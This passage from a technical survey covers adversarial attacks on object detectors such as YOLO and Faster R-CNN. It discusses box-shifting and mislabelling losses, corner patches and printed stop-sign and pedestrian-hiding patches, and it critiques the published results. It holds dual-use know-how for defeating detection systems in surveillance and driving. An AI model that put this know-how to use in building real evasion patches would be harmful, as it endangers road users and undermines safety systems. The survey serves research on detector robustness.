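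The sigmoid also means that each further pixel of shift requires a larger change in t_x. On the coarse grid, raising t_x from 0 to 1 moves the centre 7.4 pixels, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 4.8, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 2.3.

Width and height are much easier to change. If the centre stays put and the raw outputs t_w and t_h both rise or both fall, by a and b, the IoU with the old box is

IoU = exp(−(a + b))

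which drops below 0.5 once a and b add up to more than 0.69. Raising each by 0.35 is enough, and makes the box about 1.4 times as wide and as high. Raising t_x by 0.69 instead moves the 100 by 100 box only 5.3 pixels, for an IoU of 0.90.

Other designs allow longer moves. Redmon and Farhadi tried the usual anchor method, which predicts the centre's offset as a multiple of the anchor's width or height, but found that it made training less stable. That method doesn't confine the centre to a cell, so an offset of 0.34 would make a box of the anchor's size miss. YOLOv8 predicts the distances from a grid point to the four sides, and these can't be negative, so the box has to contain its grid point. A 100-pixel box centred on that point can slide 50 pixels either way, which lowers the IoU to 0.33. An attacker can therefore shift a box further with YOLOv8's head than with YOLOv3's, at least for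 large objects.

### When a badly placed box wins

In YOLOv3, a larger shift requires a candidate from another cell to replace the original box. ShiftAttack, which H. Li and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. According to Winter and colleagues, it selects candidates that overlap the object poorly and raises their confidence above that of the well-placed ones. NMS then deletes the well-placed boxes as duplicates.

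Suppose the detector's best box sits 10 pixels to the right of a 100 by 100 object (IoU 0.82), and a weaker candidate sits 40 pixels to the right (IoU 0.43). The two boxes are 30 pixels apart, so their IoU with each other is 0.54. On the clean image, NMS at a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first box and deletes the second. If a perturbation makes the second box more confident than the first, even if neither box crosses the confidence threshold, NMS deletes the first, and the only remaining detection counts as a miss.

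Making NMS replace a good box with a shifted one causes a miss only if the good box is already slightly off or the NMS threshold is below 0.5. If a candidate above the confidence threshold fits the object exactly, NMS can delete it only in favour of a box of the same class that overlaps it by more than the NMS threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, that box must also overlap the object by more than 0.5, so it counts as a correct detection too. At 0.45, a box 100 pixels wide can replace a perfect one and still miss if it is shifted about 33 to 38 pixels to one side. YOLOv3's boxes are rarely exact, so the attacker can usually use a wider range of shifts.

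Raising the NMS threshold helps against this attack. At 0.6, NMS would keep both boxes in the example, and the object would still have a correct detection alongside a false one. However, a higher threshold also lets more ordinary duplicates through. In a detector without NMS, the shifted box can't remove the good one, so the attacker would also have to lower the good box's confidence.

Under ShiftAttack's measure of success, an attack on an object succeeds if no correct detection matches the object any more and a false positive with the same label still overlaps it sufficiently. Because this excludes objects that vanish, it measures displacement better than a fall in mAP does. According to Winter and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested the attack on COCO and PASCAL VOC with YOLO, RetinaNet, anchor-free and transformer-based detectors, among others. Winter and colleagues list no public code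 for ShiftAttack and left it out of their benchmark, so the benchmark doesn't compare it with TOG or OSFD.

Boxes can also shift as a side effect of an attack meant to hide objects. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that an attack on confidence alone mostly lowers the scores of the boxes that fit best. A looser box with moderate confidence may then survive NMS and become the final output. The paper therefore adds IoU to its loss to lower both the overlap and the confidence of the strongest candidates.

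### Patches that push boxes sideways

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, attacked box positions directly, using small patches whose location, shape and texture they optimised together. Their loss for shifting a box is

L(shift) = Σᵢ IoU(bᵢ, b) · Rₓ(bᵢ)

where b is the target object's box, the bᵢ are all the candidates that could detect the object, and Rₓ is the horizontal offset that the network predicts for a candidate. Lowering this loss pushes all the candidates in the same direction, with the best-placed ones weighted most heavily.

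When Zhu and colleagues tried to hide people from YOLOv3 by attacking only the most confident box, the patches had to cover 13.0% of the person on average. Attacking all the candidates with the weighted sum reduced this to 5.6%. The comparison was made only for hiding, but one well-placed candidate can also undo a shifting attack.

The main tests used 1,454 COCO photographs of people and 1,096 frames from D²-City, a set of driving videos. Every target was large, unobstructed and correctly detected by all four detectors before the attack. These are the average patch areas needed, as a percentage of the object's area:

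| | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a person | 5.61 | 6.39 | 9.36 | 9.70 |
| Shift a person's box | 8.31 | 8.83 | 13.85 | 14.11 |
| Hide a car | 2.81 | 3.88 | 4.67 | 4.68 |
| Shift a car's box | 11.66 | 7.91 | 8.01 | 7.93 |

In every detector, shifting a person's box took roughly one and a half times the patch area needed to hide the person. For cars, shifting took about twice the area or less in three of the detectors but more than four times in YOLOv3, which was the easiest detector to attack when hiding cars and the hardest when shifting their boxes. The cell limit may explain this. The attack moves boxes horizontally, and a car is usually wider than a person, so a shift of a third of its width is more likely to exceed what YOLOv3's sigmoid allows. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

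The "shift" rows also include attacks that didn't shift a box. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever no box of the correct class has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, which is also the case when the detector misses the object or mislabels it. In one example, two of the older patch methods they compared counted as successful only because Mask R-CNN no longer detected the person. In other examples, the box shrank.

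The name of the car test, "shifting a car to the wrong lane", overstates what success means. A car is about 1.8 metres wide, so a sideways shift of a third of its width is about 0.6 metres, while a lane is often around 3.5 metres wide. If the car's box is 100 pixels wide, moving it a whole lane would take about 190 pixels, or six coarse cells. The new box wouldn't overlap the old one, so NMS would keep both. To make the car seem to be in the next lane, an attacker would have to hide the real car and create a false one beside it.

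### Why attacks on the box loss look weak

In Choi and Tian's tests on YOLOv4, raising the localisation loss did much less damage than raising the objectness loss, and ten steps on the localisation loss did hardly more than one. This could mean that YOLO's boxes are robust, but it is at least as likely that the loss was a poor guide for the attack, since extra steps normally help when the gradient is useful.

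The weakness of attacks that shift boxes comes partly from how researchers measure damage. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that optimising IoU alone can reduce it to around 0.6, which leaves the object detectable. A box with that IoU still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but would be a miss at 0.75. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* predicts that objects whose boxes fit poorly to begin with should be easier to attack. At a threshold of 0.5, a 100-pixel box that is already 20 pixels off needs to shift only another 14 to count as a miss.

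YOLOv3's box loss also has a gradient problem. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and correct raw coordinates, so its gradient is proportional to that difference. When a box fits perfectly, the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no information about how to change the image. This happens to every box at once if the attacker uses the model's own clean output as the correct answer, as TOG's untargeted attack does. Starting from a slightly randomised image would fix this. YOLOv4 uses CIoU instead of squared error, so this problem can't explain Choi and Tian's results.

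Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, blame the loss too. They tried existing attacks, including Choi and Tian's, on YOLO models for aerial photographs, and almost all the models kept an mAP above 10%. They argue that raising CIoU mostly changes a box's proportions and has little effect on its actual size. To deform boxes more, they added a term that is meant to stretch the long side and shrink the short one:

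r = σ( min(w/w*, h/h*) / max(w/w*, h/h*) )

L(deform) = 1 − r · (S* / S)

Here w, h and S are the predicted box's width, height and area, and the stars mark the real box.

In the formula as printed, the ratio inside the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so r varies only between 0.5 and 0.73, rather than from near 0 for a badly deformed box to 1 for a perfect one, as Dai and colleagues intend. Area therefore affects the score more than r does. A box that doubles in both width and height scores 0.82, while one that doubles in width and halves in height scores 0.44. The term mostly rewards larger boxes, which is still a sensible goal because size is the easiest part of a box to change.

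In the paper's best experiment on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, the new term lowered accuracy under attack from 3.08% to 0.8%. The paper describes this as a 74% reduction, but the attack had already removed nearly all of the accuracy without the new term. The full loss also contains confidence, class and CIoU terms, so the result doesn't show what an attack on boxes alone could do.

The weak results seem to come mostly from the loss and the metric. The cell limit gives YOLOv3 some protection against moving the centres of large boxes, but nothing comparable protects their width and height. Daedalus also produced thousands of small boxes per image. A better test would resize all the strong candidate boxes for an object, keep their confidence high, and report AP at several IoU thresholds.

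### What a misplaced box does to distance and tracking

Redmon and Farhadi doubt that strict IoU thresholds matter much. They cite a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from 0.5 by eye, even with training, and argue that a wrong label is much more obvious than a slightly shifted box. Their argument is reasonable for someone looking at a photograph, but less so for software that calculates with the coordinates.

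Some single-camera systems estimate distance from the height of the box:

distance = f · H / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's assumed real height and h the height of its box in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres has a box 50 pixels high. Raising t_h by 0.35 makes the box 71 pixels high, and the estimate falls to 21 metres. Lowering t_h by 0.35 gives 35 pixels and an estimate of 43 metres. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.70 with the original, so an evaluation at 0.5 would record two correct detections. A system that measures distance with lidar or stereo cameras would be less exposed to this error.

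The effect on a tracker depends on whether the shift is steady. Many trackers match each new box to the existing track it overlaps most. If every frame shifts the box by the same amount, the shifted boxes still overlap and the track continues in slightly the wrong place. A sudden shift is worse. If a box around a 1.8-metre-wide car jumps by 34% of its width between two frames at 30 frames per second, the car appears to move sideways at about 18 metres per second. Trackers partly smooth out such jumps, but a large enough one could break the match and start a second track.

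These figures come from geometry, not from tests of a driving system. Zhu and colleagues warn that a shifted box could cause a collision, but they tested separate video frames, one per second, without a tracker or planner. They showed that the boxes can be wrong, but not whether a car would act on them.

### Wrong labels under independent class scores

*Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* defines a mislabelling attack as one that makes the detector assign a chosen class to a particular object while changing its box as little as possible.

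To replace one label with another in YOLOv3, an attacker has to change two class scores separately. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.9, a "dog" logit of 3 and a "car" logit of −4, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. A class then needs a score of at least 0.56, or a logit of 0.22, to pass the threshold. If the attacker raises the "car" logit to 0.3, the detector reports a car with a confidence of 0.52, but it still reports a dog at 0.86 for the same box. Raising the "car" logit to 4 makes car the top class at 0.88 but leaves the dog detection unchanged.

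What the attacker needs depends on what the software reports:

- If it reports only the top class, "car" has to overtake "dog". The attacker has to close a gap of 7 and can do so by raising one logit, lowering the other, or both.
- If it reports every class above the threshold, "car" has to rise by at least 4.2 and "dog" has to fall by at least 2.8. The total is the same, but the attacker can't choose how to divide it.

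With a softmax over just these two classes, raising "car" to 4 would by itself push "dog" from nearly 1 down to 0.27.

An attack that stops partway can also make the object vanish from the detector's output. If both logits reach −0.5, the highest confidence is 0.34 and the detector reports nothing. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues treat vanishing as a special case of mislabelling in which the wrong class is "background". Some of the patches they tested made Faster R-CNN miss a person, while others made it label the same person as a bird.

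Duplicate detections also make an object harder to mislabel. YOLOv3 usually applies NMS to each class separately, so a confident "car" box doesn't remove a weaker "dog" box in the same place. If the attack relabels only the best candidate, another may still be labeled "dog". The attacker has to change the label of every candidate above the threshold, or lower the confidence of those that keep the right label. NMS that ignored class labels would make the attack easier, because the attacker would only need to relabel the most confident box, which would then remove the others.

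A suitable loss can lower the true class's score and raise the false one's at the same time. If the true class is "dog" and the target label is "car", the slope of the class loss with respect to each logit is the current score minus the target value, which is +0.95 for "dog" and −0.98 for "car". An attack that lowers this loss therefore pushes "dog" down about as hard as it pushes "car" up. TOG's mislabelling attack works this way and cut YOLOv3's mAP to low single figures. TOG also keeps the original boxes and objectness in its target. The mislabelling attack in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* uses only the class loss on YOLOv3, so it doesn't prevent the box from drifting or its objectness from falling.

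Two confident labels on one box could be a sign of an attack. No object in COCO is both a dog and a car, so software could flag a box with both labels, but this rule would fail on datasets where "woman" and "person" are both correct. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it by also lowering the true class's score. Other checks flag labels that rarely occur together in one scene. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that evade these checks by choosing wrong labels that fit the other objects in the picture. CAA also relabels the neighbouring objects to make the false label look more plausible.

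## Patches, surrounding context and printed attacks

An adversarial patch changes one small region of an image and leaves every other pixel alone. If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and z is the patch, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · z

The pixels of the patch z can take any valid colour, so there is no budget ε. An attacker can also print a patch and hold it up to a camera, whereas changing every pixel slightly requires access to the image itself. Attackers usually put the patch on the object they want to hide, but in YOLO a patch in one corner can also affect detections elsewhere in the image.

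### How much of the image each output uses

The receptive field of an output is the part of the image that can influence it. In YOLOv3, this is much larger than a grid cell. Each 3×3 convolution combines a position with its neighbours, which widens the receptive field by twice the spacing between positions. That spacing is 1 pixel in the image itself and 32 pixels on the 13 by 13 map, so the late layers add the most. For the coarse grid, the layers add up as follows:

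| Spacing of the layer's input | 3×3 layers | Width added | Receptive field so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 px | 2 | 4 px | 5 px |
| 2 px | 2 | 8 px | 13 px |
| 4 px | 3 | 24 px | 37 px |
| 8 px | 9 | 144 px | 181 px |
| 16 px | 9 | 288 px | 469 px |
| 32 px | 7 | 448 px | 917 px |

The final width is more than twice the width of a 416 by 416 image. Even the output for the top left cell reaches about 458 pixels in every direction, far enough to include the opposite corner. The medium and fine grids reuse the deep features, so their outputs also cover the whole image.

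Patches can affect detections elsewhere in the image because of a change that made detectors faster. R-CNN, an early two-stage detector, ran its network separately on every proposed region, so a patch outside a region couldn't affect that region's label. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) points out that R-CNN was much slower and less accurate than its successors. YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN compute features once for the whole image and share them among all detections.

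The receptive field only limits which pixels can affect an output. Pixels near its centre usually matter far more than those at its edge, because more paths through the network connect them to the output. A patch can partly make up for a weak position by changing its pixels a lot. In a linear model with equal weights everywhere, the effect on the output depends only on the total change. Changing all 519,168 pixel values of a 416 by 416 image by 8/255 gives a total of about 16,300. Changing the 30,000 pixel values of a 100 by 100 patch by half the full range gives a similar total of 15,000.

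### Patches that don't touch the object

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, trained a 40 by 40 pixel pattern that sits in a corner of the image. They used the detector's own loss with a false target that lists a single object, the patch itself. A detector that matched this target perfectly would report the patch and nothing else. They tested it on PASCAL VOC with an early version of YOLO, whose grid they changed from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10, and with Faster R-CNN:

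| | YOLO, mAP | Faster R-CNN, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 65.7 | 75.1 |
| Patch with no class of its own | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Patch posing as a chosen class | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Patch trained on the other detector | 0.02 | 1.7 |

The paper reports 0 for YOLO, but the scores it lists for the 20 classes average 3.4. The bottom row is also odd, because the patch trained on Faster R-CNN hurt YOLO more than the patches trained on YOLO did.

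A flaw in the method may explain this. Lee and Kolter (2019) found in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that DPatch never limits its pixel values to the valid range, so its patches contain values that no image file, screen or printer can reproduce. Values that large could probably disrupt almost any network.

Lee and Kolter compared DPatch with their own method on YOLOv3 and COCO. Their method raises the loss on the real objects and has no false target.

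| | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, any pixel values | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Lee and Kolter, any pixel values | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, valid colours | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, valid colours | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

DPatch loses most of its effect when it is restricted to valid colours. However, the tests with valid colours also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, while the other tests kept a 120 by 120 patch in the top left corner, so the drop may not be due to colour alone.

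Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch fails because the patch lies in one grid cell, whose terms dominate the loss, so the detector can keep reporting the real objects without raising the loss much. That can't be the whole explanation, because TOG's vanishing attack hides objects very well when the attacker may change the whole image, even though its empty target differs from DPatch's only in lacking the patch's box.

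Their own scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Raising the loss also creates false boxes, and their plots show that the patch attracts most of the confident candidate boxes. A low mAP could therefore come partly from false detections on the patch rather than from missed objects.

Lee and Kolter also printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam running YOLOv3. It hid objects that it didn't touch, including moving ones. The effect was weaker on distant objects. At the sides of the picture, the patch had to be larger, and it failed to hide the most confident detections. They don't give a success rate for this test.

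They suggest that a sign on the sidewalk could hide every pedestrian and car from a self-driving car's cameras. This is doubtful because they trained the patch at 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a sign 20 metres away would have to be about 4.4 metres wide to fill 80 pixels.

### What happens without the context

Saha and colleagues designed a cleaner test of whether a distant patch can make real objects disappear. They attacked YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC with a 100 by 100 patch in the top left corner, and used only images in which no object of the target class overlapped the patch. They ignored false detections on the patch when computing mAP. The attack lowered the class score but did not target objectness, because they wanted to remove correct detections, not add false ones.

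With a new patch for every image, mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. A plain white patch and a patch of random noise left it at 76.3 and 76.2, so covering the corner did not by itself lower mAP. Attacking objectness instead lowered mAP only to 58.5, even with eight times as many steps. Attacking objectness from a distance was therefore less effective, although objectness was the easier score to attack in Choi and Tian's whole-image tests.

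A universal patch, trained once per class and tested on new images, did about as much damage as one made for each image. The effect varied widely between classes, with AP falling from 79 to 30 for aeroplanes but hardly changing for dining tables. YOLOv2 may rely more on the background for aeroplanes, which usually appear against sky or a runway, though dining tables also have typical surroundings. On KITTI's driving images, the universal patch lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people, even though the top left corner almost never contains either.

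Saha and colleagues then tried to make YOLOv2 use less context:

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, clean | mAP, universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Only 1×1 filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained with objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained with a penalty on outside influence | 76.1 | 64.8 |

The version with 1×1 filters is the best evidence that the attack works through context. These filters don't combine neighbouring positions, so each output depends on a region of the image only about 182 pixels wide, by the arithmetic used for YOLOv3. Most objects are then too far from the patch for it to affect their detection, and the attack stops working. But clean accuracy falls by 17 points, a larger drop than the patch would cause in an unchanged YOLOv2 on many classes.

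The penalty is more practical. For each detection, it measures how strongly the confidence depends on the features at every position of an intermediate map, and scales these values to add up to 1. The extra loss is

L(context) = − Σ β(i, j), summed over positions (i, j) inside the detected box

where β is a position's share of the total. If 60% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.6, and training pushes it towards −1.

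This recovered 8.6 of the 20.6 points that the universal patch had removed, but lowered the score on clean images by 0.8 points. It probably couldn't recover the rest because each position on the intermediate map covers about 166 pixels of the image. A position near the edge of a box therefore carries information from well outside the box, which the penalty counts as inside.

### The stop signs that detectors still found

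Most physical attacks put the pattern on the object itself. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues made two road-sign classifiers mislabel stop signs by putting posters and stickers on them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from that study. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

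Lu and colleagues offered several explanations:

- Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it before giving it to the classifier. This removes most of the effect of distance and position.
- Their classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few altered pixels count for a lot.
- A detector has to find its own box and rarely centres it exactly, so the pattern appears at varying positions within the box.
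- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which the crop had removed.

These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool. The test is weaker evidence, because Evtimov and colleagues had made the signs for two small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Perturbations often fail on a different model, so the result may only reflect poor transfer. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune.

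That changed two months later with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which also attributed the earlier failure to cropping. *ShapeShifter* (2018) produced printed stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN. The changes to the signs were conspicuous, and the paper concedes that people would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted the classifier attack to YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They lowered the highest stop-sign probability over all of the detector's boxes, so that another box could not detect the sign once the best one was suppressed. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. They solved this by varying the sign's position and rotation during the optimisation.

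They then filmed the signs while approaching from 30 feet (about 9 metres) until the sign left the picture. The poster covered the whole sign and the stickers only two strips of it. These are the shares of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
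| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The figures for Faster R-CNN probably overstate the attack's effectiveness, because its confidence threshold was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for YOLOv2, and a higher threshold makes any object easier to hide. There is also no miss rate for an ordinary sign filmed the same way, which matters because Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO misses small, distant signs even without an attack.

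Each figure comes from about 200 to 250 consecutive frames, or only a few seconds of video. A car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about two thirds of a second and needs nearly 30 metres to stop. A self-driving car would have to detect the sign well before the point where these videos begin, so the tests leave out the distances that matter most for stopping.

Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs. When several were placed on an office wall or cupboard, YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They describe these results as preliminary.

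*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether stop-sign attacks matter, since putting a bag over a sign or knocking it down is much easier than computing an adversarial sticker, and self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs. The argument is convincing for attacks that hide a sign from the detector, although a city would probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one that just seems to have graffiti on it.

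### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern computed for one photograph often stops working after a small change in distance or light. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, a method from Athalye and colleagues that uses the average loss over many scenes and simulated viewing conditions:

maximise the average, over scenes x and conditions t, of L(θ, A(z, x, t), y)

Here t is a condition, such as an angle or a brightness, and A is the image that results from placing patch z in scene x under t.

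Averaging over views favors a pattern that works reliably across them, even if it works less well from the best angle. Suppose half of all views are frontal and half are oblique. A pattern that hides a sign in every frontal view but in no oblique one succeeds 50% of the time. A pattern that succeeds in 70% of each is better on average, though it is worse from the front.

The average only covers the conditions that the attacker simulates. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) used a screen to show three cameras, each running YOLOv3, patches meant to create false objects. Patches made with ShapeShifter's method, which doesn't simulate tilting in three dimensions, produced a false person in all three cameras in 48% of tests when shown flat, but in only 3% when shown on a rendered billboard turned at an angle. For false cars, the rate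 fell from 37% to 7%.

Răduţoiu and colleagues added three-dimensional rendering to the optimisation, which made the patches much more reliable on the billboard. But the patches were less effective on a T-shirt, which the optimisation hadn't included.

### Hiding people

People are harder to cover with one pattern than stop signs because their clothes, poses and proportions vary. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, trained a patch for a cardboard square of about 40 by 40 centimetres, which a person holds in front of the body. They tried lowering YOLOv2's objectness score, its "person" score, or the product of the two. These are the shares of people that YOLOv2 still found in the Inria photographs, a set of pictures of pedestrians:

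| Patch | People found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% by definition because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers. The unoptimised noise patch hid some people just by covering part of the body. That effect accounts for about 13 of the 74 points that the objectness patch removed.

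Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector relabel people as another class instead of missing them. One patch trained to lower the product of the objectness and "person" scores looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Lowering objectness suppresses a detection whatever its class, which probably explains why it worked better here.

The percentages come from patches that Thys and colleagues added to photographs digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and report that it was quite effective, but they didn't count the frames in which it worked. The patch had to be near the centre of the body, where it had been during training, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

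### Tests on current detectors

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, applied much the same attack to 11 current models. They trained a separate patch for each model, with full access to its weights, on 1,324 single-person photographs and tested it on 331 others. The patch is centred on the person, and its sides are half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. It covers about 8% of a box that is three times as tall as it is wide.

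Their measure of success removes the effect of covering the body. They first put a plain grey square where the patch will go and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these images in which the patch makes the detection fail. If a model finds 90 of 100 people with the grey square in place and the patch defeats 60 of those detections, the rate is 67%.

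At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the rate was 78.3% for YOLO11s, 65.3% for YOLO26s and 61.9% for RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector. In most failures the model detected no person, but in 3 to 8% of the images it output a misplaced box.

The rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
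| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

A patch usually lowers the detector's confidence score for a person without bringing it to zero, so the detector finds some of the hidden people again at a lower threshold. YOLO11s gains little from a lower threshold, so its patch must push most people's scores below 0.1. Many of the people that RT-DETRv2 misses at a threshold of 0.5 still score between 0.1 and 0.5.

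Liang and colleagues also tried the same patches on 999 images from Waymo's self-driving cars, none of which had been used to train the patches. The rate rose to 86.1% for YOLO11s and 80.4% for RT-DETRv2 but fell to 38.7% for YOLO26s. YOLO26s looks slightly easier to fool than RT-DETRv2 on the first set of images but much harder on the second, so neither result is enough to rank the two models.

All of these patches were added digitally to existing photographs. "Physical" in the title refers to the kind of attack, not to the tests. The only physical evidence comes from photographs of people wearing shirts with adversarial patterns made for older detectors. When no new patch was added, YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 found the person in all 41 test images of this kind. A shirt that works today may therefore stop working when the camera's owner updates the software.

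Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report much better transfer. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers confidence, the overlap with the real person, and the overlap between confident boxes. They trained one patch on each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight. These are the results on the Inria photographs, where the score without a patch is 100 by definition:

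| Detector under attack | Patch trained on it | Patches trained on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 0.1–1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 | 9.4–14.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 5.0–10.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.4 | 12.4–20.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0 | 14.8–25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 32.2–44.3 |

The paper is inconsistent about which detector was the victim. Its text supports the arrangement used here, but the labels in its results table reverse it. The text's version is also more plausible, because otherwise a patch trained on YOLOv2 would work better against nearly every other detector than the patch trained on that detector.

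These tests did not include a plain grey square as a control, so the measured drop includes any effect of covering the body. With UPC, an older patch in the same comparison, scores were still 49 to 64. If UPC was the same size as the newer patch, covering the body can explain at most about half of the newer patch's drop.

The third loss term penalises overlap between boxes, but its purpose is unclear. Yan and colleagues say that it helps NMS delete the confident boxes, yet boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive NMS, as Daedalus demonstrated. It may still help, because lowering the boxes' confidence also reduces the term.

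### Distance, angle, light and video

Yan and colleagues printed their patch at 24 by 24 centimetres and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, which is implausibly short for a camera on a ceiling or lamp post. With a 60-degree camera and a 640-pixel input, the patch is 89 pixels wide at 1.5 metres but only 13 pixels wide at 10 metres. A sharper camera wouldn't change this unless the detector also used a larger input. Eykholt and colleagues noticed the same limit with their signs. From far away, only the shape, colour and lettering remained visible, and the attack failed.

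Digital tests show only part of this problem. Liang and colleagues shrink the patch along with the person, so their images include small patches, but not the blur and colour errors that a printer and a camera lens add.

The patch also worked best from the front, and Yan and colleagues tested it only up to 30 degrees to either side. A person who turns around takes the patch out of view, so surveillance cameras on opposite walls would be much harder to fool than one camera, unless the pattern covered the whole body.

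Several cameras on one car offer less protection. Răduţoiu and colleagues placed three cameras 70 centimetres apart, so the outer ones viewed a patch at an angle of 35 degrees from 1 metre away and 19 degrees from 2 metres. Their own patches still fooled at least one camera in 71% of tests. At 20 metres the angle would be only 2 degrees, so all three cameras would have nearly the same view. Protection also depends on how the car combines detections. If it accepts any object detected by a single camera, an attacker has to fool every camera to hide an object but only one to create a false object.

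The evidence on lighting is limited. Eykholt and colleagues' poster and stickers had lower success rates outdoors than indoors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, but the background and the camera's movement may have changed as well as the light. Liang and colleagues left out Waymo's night images, so their results apply only to daylight.

The outdoor poster made YOLOv2 miss the stop sign in 72.5% of video frames. If misses were independent, YOLOv2 would still detect the sign at least once in ten frames 96% of the time, but in six or more of the ten only 3% of the time. The attack would therefore nearly always fail if the driving software acted on a single detection, but nearly always succeed if it required a majority. Consecutive frames look alike, so misses probably cluster and the real figures would be less extreme. Eykholt and colleagues expect real systems to rely on a majority,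 but they tested only the detector, not the software that decides whether to brake.

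## Comparison with region-based and transformer detectors

Perturbations made for one detector often work poorly on another, partly because detectors work differently. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage gives attackers a target that YOLOv3 lacks, while transformer detectors such as DETR have no proposals and usually no non-maximum suppression (NMS). A detector's design determines which attacks apply to it. It is harder to tell whether design also makes some detectors more robust, because detectors with different designs usually also differ in backbone, training and software.

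### Faster R-CNN's proposal stage

In the original version, which Ren, He and colleagues published in 2015, Faster R-CNN works as follows:

1. The backbone computes one feature map for the whole image.
2. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), predicts an objectness score and a box adjustment for each of nine anchors at every position of the map. A photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors.
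3. NMS removes near-duplicates, and the 300 boxes with the highest scores become the proposals.
4. The second stage crops the features inside each proposal and predicts a class and a refined box. Its softmax covers all the object classes plus "background".
5. Another round of NMS gives the final detections.

The RPN passes on its 300 highest-scoring boxes, however low their scores, so the attacker can't remove boxes by pushing their scores below a threshold. If an attack lowered every objectness logit by the same amount, the same 300 boxes would go through. To lose an object at this stage, the attacker has to make every box that covers it rank below 300 others, or move those boxes off the object.

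If good proposals get through, the attacker can still make the second stage label them "background". The softmax makes this easier because raising the "background" score lowers the scores of all the object classes at once.

### DAG, RAP and UEA

Xie, Wang and colleagues published DAG (Dense Adversary Generation) in 2017. It picks a wrong label for every proposal on an object and then lowers

Σₙ [ z(n, true) − z(n, wrong) ]

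where z(n, c) is the second stage's logit for proposal n and class c. The sum covers only the proposals that still have the right label, so the attack stops spending effort on a proposal once its label has changed.

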